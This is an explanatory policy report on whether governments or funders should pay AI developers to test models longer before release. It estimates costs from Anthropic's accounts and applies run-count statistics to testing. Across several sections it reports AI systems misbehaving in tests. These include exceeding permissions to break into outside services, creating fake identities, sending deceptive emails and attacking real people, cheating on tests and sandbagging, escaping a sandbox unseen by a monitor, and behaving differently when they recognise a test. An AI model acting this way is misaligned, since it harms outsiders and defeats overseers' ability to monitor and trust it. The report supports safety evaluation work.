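# Paying AI Developers for Extra Safety Testing Time

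## Why developers may test less than the public would want

Pre-release testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer offers it to users. Developers here are companies that train their own leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They largely choose for themselves how long to test. A government or private funder could offer them a testing payment, meaning money, computing power or another benefit in return for testing longer than they otherwise would.

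In economic theory, a firm tends to spend too little on a precaution when it bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. This is the argument for paying AI developers to do extra safety testing, but there is no good measurement of how far it holds for them.

### What the testing consists of

Some tests measure dangerous abilities by setting the model tasks that a malicious user might want done and seeing how far it gets. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, US government evaluators look for routes to making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed for this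 work. An ordinary model refuses to help with a weapon, which reveals little about what it could do if somebody got round the safeguards.

Other tests examine how the model behaves under pressure, or when nobody seems to be watching. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to bypass its safeguards. Testers also give models long tasks in simulated workplaces and look for deception or actions that exceed the model's permissions.

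The developer's own staff do most safety testing, and outsiders do some. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Much of this work is continuous and isn't tied to the weeks before a launch, so it is hard to say how long a developer tested a model.

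The developer pays for its own testers and their computing power, and it loses revenue if the release has to wait. Governments pay for their own evaluators. The US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Companies also give governments some resources. When Britain announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

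### Costs inside the firm, harms outside it

Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a decision, so the decision-maker doesn't count it. A developer that releases a product late loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, but a bad release can hurt people who never bought the product, such as hospital patients when an attacker uses it to disable the hospital's computers.

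Several AI incidents in 2026 support the claim that outsiders bear such costs. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) described how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test, broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes there. Agents running on OpenAI's models had earlier breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters.

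These cases support the argument but also complicate it, because all three happened during testing. A careless test can harm outsiders just as a careless release can, so a longer test in a poorly contained environment exposes them for longer. A funder who paid by the week without asking about containment could fund some of the harm it wanted to prevent.

Harm after release can also occur without an attack. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Site owners bore the cost of the shutdown, though they may also have benefited from learning of the flaws before criminals did. Neither the cost nor any such benefit appeared in the AI companies' accounts.

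Courts could in principle close the gap by making developers compensate everyone their models harm, so that developers would weigh those losses as their own. But a company can pay out no more than it has, and limited liability means its owners can lose no more than they invested. Past that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Economists call a company that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Victims would also have to trace their loss to a particular model, which is difficult when a criminal has used several tools and hidden the evidence.

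The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and another month of testing has an even chance of finding the fault in time. Releasing the model with the fault would cause $40 billion in total harm, but the developer is worth $5 billion and can lose at most that much. The extra month costs the developer $100 million in staff, computing power and lost sales. Users who must wait lose another $60 million in value beyond the price they would have paid.

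The extra month has a 1 in 200 chance (0.01 × 0.5) of preventing the disaster. Each party's average benefit from the test is its loss from the disaster multiplied by that chance.

| | Developer | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $25 million | $175 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the extra month | $100 million | $60 million | $160 million |
| Net gain or loss | −$75 million | +$115 million | +$40 million |

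Society as a whole gains $40 million on average from the extra month, but the developer loses $75 million, so a purely self-interested developer will skip the test. Its minimum acceptable payment is $75 million, which would leave it no worse off. Everyone else would come out ahead at any price below $115 million, so a payment between those two amounts would benefit both sides.

The cap on the developer's losses matters most for the worst disasters. If the harm were $80 billion, the expected benefit of the test to everyone else would rise from $175 million to $375 million, while the developer's would stay at $25 million. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion, so the cap would limit their losses only at much greater harms. Below that level, their incentive to be careful depends on whether victims can prove their case.

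The example is just as sensitive in the other direction. If the chance of a hidden fault is halved to 1 in 200, the expected harm avoided falls to $100 million, well short of the $160 million cost, and early release becomes the better choice for society too. This is the main difficulty with arguing that developers test too little, because nobody knows the probability of a serious fault with much precision. Delay also has its own externality, since users go without the model's benefits while they wait. The table counts the developer's lost sales as a loss to society, but the social cost is lower where a competitor picks up those sales.

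Developers also have private reasons to test, and these raise the $25 million in the first column. A model that misbehaves drives customers away and invites lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Even as allegations, these indicate that a developer's legal exposure is well above zero. Fear of regulation also encourages testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a proposal for voluntary government testing, rested partly on the idea that developers would take part to avoid a public backlash and perhaps to head off heavier formal requirements. Competition discourages testing, because a developer that waits may lose ground to one that does not.

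### What governments obtain without paying

The United States and Britain have both secured access to unreleased models, and neither pays developers for it.

The American centre that does this work is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The companies provide access to their models, and the government shares information and does joint research with them. The centre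 did not offer payment in the announcement.

The Next Web stressed that a company can withdraw from the agreements at any time, that no statute requires it to submit a model, and that the centre cannot delay or block a release. The centre's capacity is also limited. It had fewer than 200 staff in May, and ABC News reported that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Even if a developer were willing to hold a model back for an extra month, the government evaluators might not be able to fill the month with useful work.

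President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber abilities. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order's only provision on grants told officials to find out whether existing federal programmes could fund applicants developing AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. A developer might win such a grant, but it would be for building a security tool and would not extend the developer's own testing.

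Thirty days is the limit on the government's access and is a poor guide to how long a model is tested. The period ends when the developer shares the model with selected partners, and general release typically comes later, so the practical delay can exceed a month, as the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. But a developer that runs its own final checks during the same 30 days may lose little time.

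The finished framework might settle the matter, but the administration has kept it private since completing it in August. Nolan gathered some of its reported terms. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less room for the review to overlap with the developer's own work. The models would stay in high-security environments during the review, and the developer's employees would have limited access to them. If that is right, a company would lose internal use of its best model as well as its launch date. Nothing in these reports suggests that developers would be compensated, though the unpublished framework could include such terms. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed further gaps, including which models the framework covers and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

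Critics also dispute the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily took them off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after officials approved this in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these episodes together amount to licensing. A developer that already fears an export ban has a strong reason to delay release even without being paid to do so.

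In September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them, on paper, to internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories agreed in December to hire the auditor by the end of the year. Under the accord, the developers pay for this extra scrutiny themselves. A former government negotiator objected in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord compels nothing and leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. Paying developers for extra testing time would act on those incentives.

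Britain's arrangement is older and better funded than America's. The government set up the AI Security Institute as a research body in November 2023, and it now sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release and, like its American counterpart, depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how fragile this proved in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A British payment to a developer would not obviously have solved this problem, since the obstacle was a request from the developer's own government.

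New British funding will give the institute an additional £120 million. A separate £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new technology for checking AI systems, a market made up largely of specialist firms. Both could make outside testing faster or more thorough, but neither compensates a developer for releasing a model later.

As of early December 2026, governments pay for their own evaluators, developers pay for theirs, and no publicly known programme pays a leading developer to extend its testing. Companies already grant some access for free, out of goodwill, prudence or fear, so a funder would have to offer enough to persuade them to grant more. Could a payment lengthen testing, and how large would it need to be?

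## What extra testing time is and what it can find

The extra month in the example above would give a developer more days before launch, more computing power for testing, and more hours of skilled work. A testing payment could fund any of these separately. Delaying the launch has the costs already described. Running more tests ties up chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers. Skilled staff must be paid, and a developer can't hire and train many of them in the few weeks before a launch.

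Extra testing time doesn't always make up for a shortage of access or information. METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, published a dated log of its work on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November. The next day it asked OpenAI how the company had trained the model, and it got the most important answers on 10 November. A newer checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and METR learned on the 11th that this was the final version. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. That left about two days to repeat the main tests before METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

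Extra days would have eased the rush after the bug, but the five-day wait for answers would have been just as long with more computing power. METR also failed to complete a like-for-like comparison between its own software for running the model and OpenAI's. It attributed this to its infrastructure, which engineers would have to fix.

A funder may also find that an evaluator won't accept money. METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does take access and free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and developers use them to bill for computing power.

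### What more computing power can speed up

Computing power helps most with automated tests, in which a program gives the model a task, records what it does and scores the result. Testers can run many attempts at once, so with ten times the computing power they can finish a batch in roughly a tenth of the time.

Giving each attempt more computing power helps less. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had allowed until then, and saw only modest improvement beyond 5 million.

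Tests can also become too easy to be informative. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Evaluators learn little by repeating the other 223 with a model that can already do most of them. METR needs harder tasks, and it usually finds out how long a task takes by having contractors complete it, so timing a 20-hour task takes a contractor 20 hours however many chips the evaluator has.

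Cheating creates a similar need for new tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). It considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

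Expert attacks on a model's safeguards depend on people. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The rise suggests that safeguards have improved, but it also makes short tests less informative. If an expert finds no jailbreak in an afternoon, the safeguard may be strong, or the expert may have needed another day. Several experts can work at once, but doubling the team does not halve the time, because each attempt tends to build on what the last one revealed.

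AI agents are taking over part of this work. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI described using them as adversarial auditors to search for bad behaviour that fixed tests miss. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Russian-language report on the post, reports OpenAI's caution that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. A payment in computing power could therefore support more searching than it once could, but that searching wouldn't measure the failure rate.

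To fix a fault, staff must find its cause, change the model or its training, and then test the new version. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Axios. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the training environments then in use, including tasks that gave the model a chance to cheat. Computing power can shorten the retraining, but people have to trace the cause. If the developer has set its launch date before the tests begin, a fault found late leaves no time for these steps, and the developer must delay the launch, add a filter or release the model with the fault.

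### How many runs it takes to rule out a fault

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

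For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even a rate that low can matter, because a product that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

Some faults are common enough to appear quickly. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Even at the lowest rate, about 40 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing a model cheat at least once. Other faults are much rarer. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks, according to Transformer's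 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would take about 1,200 runs to have the same chance of seeing that at least once.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model misbehaves. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, leak secrets or let a person die, and it never did. Those thirty clean runs show only that the average rate across the scenarios was probably below 9.5%. For any one scenario, ten clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 26%. These bounds come from the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for so few runs.

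Large samples also take staff time to review. In the same evaluation, METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read them and confirmed cheating in 14. The other 13 were false alarms, about 3.4% of all runs. The table applies METR's token budget and false-alarm rate to larger tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Tokens at 32 million per run | False alarms for staff to read |
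|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13 | 40 | 1.3 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 38 billion | 41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960 billion | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 trillion | 101,299 |

If a million tokens cost $10 (an invented price), the 30,000-run test would cost $9.6 million, or $1.5 million with a cap of 5 million tokens per run. If each false alarm took half an hour to read, ten reviewers would need a little over a week to read them all. A large developer or a government could run such a test, but not one for 1-in-a-million faults, at least with long tasks like these and the same method of checking.

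The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. METR's monitor caught 95% of known cases of cheating, but only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A tester who catches 79% of failures needs about 38,000 clean runs, rather than 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its results as lower bounds.

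Monitors may become less reliable. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

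Thirty thousand runs of one scenario without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in that scenario, but not in situations the tester never tried. The result also applies only to the version tested, so if the developer retrains the model to fix something else, the count in principle starts again from zero.

### How much time and computing power testing gets

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The newspaper's sources said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects more exact figures from outside evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests.

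| Model and release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | Eight days |

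All of these windows are shorter than the 30 days of government access that President Trump's order allows. They cover only outside testers, not the developer's own continuous testing. The testers did different jobs, so the table can't show whether windows have shortened since early 2025. One extra month would at least double the longest window in the table and make the shortest about five times as long.

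Public figures for computing power are harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI's Mark Chen described a shift of 5% to 10% of computing power towards safety. A month earlier OpenAI had introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for that work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The 20% applies only to the work the system covers, so if that were a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the system would add 2% to the company's total.

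Besides pre-release testing, safety spending includes monitoring of agents inside the company and research on training methods. A developer could increase either without testing any model for longer, so a funder who wants more testing would need a figure for testing alone. The number of runs, the tokens used and the staff hours spent on a named model would all be more useful than a company-wide percentage.

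### What longer access has found

The most direct evidence that extra time reveals more is also the weakest, since it is one person's recollection of testing GPT-4, a model from 2023. That tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. If that is accurate, a test lasting one or two weeks would have missed them. However, testers have since built many automated tests that they can run on the first day.

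Longer investigations by METR have also produced surprises. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later in the year METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Anthropic withheld some of the key findings from the published version.

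Neither project tested a model that was waiting for release, and in both METR had much deeper access than an evaluator normally gets, so the length of the testing alone can't explain what it found. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR raised a question that ordinary pre-release testing cannot answer: whether training has removed a model's bad behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. Answering that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, so an extra month with the same outside access to the model would not help.

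Some serious behaviour has appeared quickly once testers made the setting realistic. AISI found the 19 unauthorised actions described earlier in four days of testing, from 25 to 28 July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Seventeen of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models had internet access and large simulated company networks to attack. Designing and properly containing an environment like that may be a better use of a tester's time than repeating older tests for another month.

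The same case includes work that doesn't need to delay a release. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 records of its past tests. An evaluator with enough computing power can do this at any time because it already has the records.

### When a model recognises the test

More testing is less useful if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning during a test that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

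The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it may be in a test, and only the other 4% of runs show how it normally acts. Then 30,000 clean runs contain just 1,200 useful ones, which rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 10,000. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take 750,000 clean runs. The real loss is probably smaller, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it normally would. Nobody knows how much smaller, because finding out requires comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

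A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or written its suspicions down less often. The second explanation has become more plausible as models do more reasoning without writing it out. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

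Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested for the kind of misconduct that AISI saw in July. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested. More runs of the same tests could not settle this, because both explanations predict good results.

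A model that recognises a test can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was probably using the real GitHub, but it still treated two real software developers as part of the exercise and attacked them. It might have left them alone if it had been sure they were real. According to РБК-Украина, OpenAI similarly found that models that reasoned more about how they might be judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

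More realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and they depend more on computing power and staff than on extra time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had the new model respond instead. Transformer reported that many of OpenAI's observations about the model's misbehaviour came from this method. The developer can run such a test on a very large scale, and the conversations contain fewer artificial details that would reveal the test. An outside evaluator can do the same only if the developer shares its users' conversations or runs the test on the evaluator's behalf, so a funder would be paying for access.

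## What a delay costs a developer

In the earlier example with invented figures, the developer's minimum acceptable payment was $75 million. For a real company that payment, *P*, has four parts:

*P* = *T* + *L* + *R* − *G*

*T* is the direct cost of the staff, outside evaluators and computing power used in the tests. *L* is the profit the developer loses while the new model is not on sale. *R* is the profit it loses after the launch because rivals moved ahead during the delay and some customers did not come back. *G* is the developer's gain from testing longer, in the form of fewer lawsuits, fewer emergency repairs and a better reputation.

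A good reputation can be very valuable to a company that competes for scarce staff. In an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If *G* is larger than the other three terms together, *P* is negative and the developer will test longer without payment.

### A worked example from Anthropic's accounts

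On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and a week later it added results for July to September. Revenue that quarter was $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Over 13 weeks that is about $1,304 million a week, $415 million a week more than in the previous quarter.

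Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but selling less would not save it money, because most of the costs behind that loss, such as research and training, continue during a delay. The useful figure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's was 85% in the first half of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic's Gross Margin Rocketed to 85% From 12% in a Year* (2026).

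OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* recalculated the margin at about 55.5% by counting half of research and development spending as a cost of sales. That figure is a better measure of whether building models is profitable. But a developer with a finished model has already spent the development money, so the 85% margin is closer to what it loses by waiting.

The true loss per dollar of sales could be higher than 85 cents. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* put the commitments due in the following 12 months at about $69.8 billion. If a delay leaves chips idle, the company saves nothing on serving customers and loses the whole dollar, but it gets some of that back if it uses the chips to train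 its next model.

Only the revenue and the margin in this example come from the prospectus. The other assumptions are illustrative:

- The delayed model would have added $415 million a week in sales, the whole of the rise between the two quarters. Older models keep selling as before.
- Extra testing costs $10 million a week, about the price put earlier on a test of 30,000 runs.
- Each week of delay sends 1% of revenue to rivals, and those customers stay away for 26 weeks. According to OnlyCFO, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so customers probably reconsider their choice about twice a year.
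- The model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious fault, which would cost the developer $10 billion if it came to light after release. Extra testing has a 20% chance of finding it in one week, 50% in four weeks and 70% in twelve.

For a four-week delay, *L* is 4 × $415 million × 0.85, or about $1,413 million. *R* is 4% of weekly revenue over 26 weeks at the same margin, or 0.04 × $1,304 million × 26 × 0.85, which is about $1,153 million. *G* is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million.

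| $ million | One week | Four weeks | Twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing cost (*T*) | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Profit lost during the delay (*L*) | 353 | 1,413 | 4,238 |
| Developer's own gain (*G*) | −20 | −50 | −70 |
| **Payment if no lead is lost** | **343** | **1,403** | **4,288** |
| Lasting loss at 1% a week (*R*) | 288 | 1,153 | 3,459 |
| **Payment at 1% a week** | **631** | **2,556** | **7,747** |
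| **Payment at 3% a week** | **1,208** | **4,862** | **14,665** |

Testing is one of the smallest costs of a delay. Four extra weeks of tests cost $40 million, but the developer would need $1.4 billion in compensation even if it lost no customers permanently, and $4.9 billion if it lost 3% of revenue for each week of delay.

The lasting loss would not grow in proportion to the delay's length. A week's delay may cost nothing if no rival launches during it, but a great deal if one does. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. If a one-week delay drove away one of the five for 26 weeks, and that customer supplied the group's average of 5% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion in profit, more than it would lose from a four-week delay that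 drove away no customers.

The assumed loss of sales is probably too high. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic's prospectus attributes growth in usage, and so in revenue, to new models. But some of the rise in revenue must have come from new customers and wider use of existing models. If the delayed model would have brought in only a quarter of the rise, the payment for a four-week delay with no lost lead falls from $1.4 billion to about $340 million.

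The estimate of the developer's own gain may be too low. The Standard reported that some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion shortly before it listed. A fault that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost shareholders $150 billion, so a 1 in 200 chance of preventing it is worth $750 million. Combined with the lower figure for lost sales, this makes *P* about −$360 million. Under defensible assumptions, then, the price of the same four weeks ranges from below zero to nearly $5 billion.

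At the table's figures, CAISI's official budget of $10 million a year would pay for one week of testing, or cover less than five hours of the profit lost to a delay. The cheapest delay, one week with no lasting loss, would cost more than 34 years of that budget. The government could therefore either ask Congress for far more money or pay only for testing that does not delay a release.

Paying a smaller developer would cost less. Under otherwise the same assumptions, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would need about $250 million for four weeks. But its model might also be less capable and need the extra month less.

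### Four delays in 2026

Developers delayed or withdrew models several times in 2026 without any testing payment, and these cases give some check on the formula.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by the software blog Tech Trenches). He was defending the company's record, and the accounts neither confirm nor refute his claim. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, although Anthropic held Mythos back for most of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sales of older models can evidently grow very fast while the best model is held back, which is another reason to think that the table overstates *L*. Sales might have grown even faster with Mythos, but nobody can observe that.

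The export controls of 12 June took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, until 1 July. At the table's rate of $353 million a week, that would cost just under $1 billion in profit. The real figure could be higher because customers already relied on these models in their work, which isn't the case for a model that hasn't launched.

Anthropic's growth then fell to 47% in the third quarter. The slowdown may reflect the lasting loss that *R* stands for, but the published figures do not separate the effect of the withdrawal from other possible causes. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed models that users disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI.

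In late September OpenAI decided not to release a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven extra weeks for a new flagship. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and the company evidently judged that releasing the model would be worse for it than waiting. *P* in the formula was therefore negative for this delay, and a funder who had paid for it would have wasted the money.

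Anthropic's latest delay is to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained a stronger model. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were still moving. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

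### Delaying a release and delaying training

When a developer delays a release, it has a finished model that testers can examine. It loses sales immediately, but its research doesn't have to slow down, because its own staff can keep using the model.

When a developer delays training, it has no new model to test. Its existing models stay on sale, and it can still release others. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month in which it had planned to start pretraining their successor. The cost comes later, if the successor reaches the market late and a rival gets there first. Paying for a training delay would not give a funder longer pre-release testing, though the developer may use the time to improve its security or prepare better tests.

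Anthropic has also adopted a third kind of delay. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead. The delay slows the company's research but need not reduce its sales, since the 14 days can overlap with the tests it already runs before a launch.

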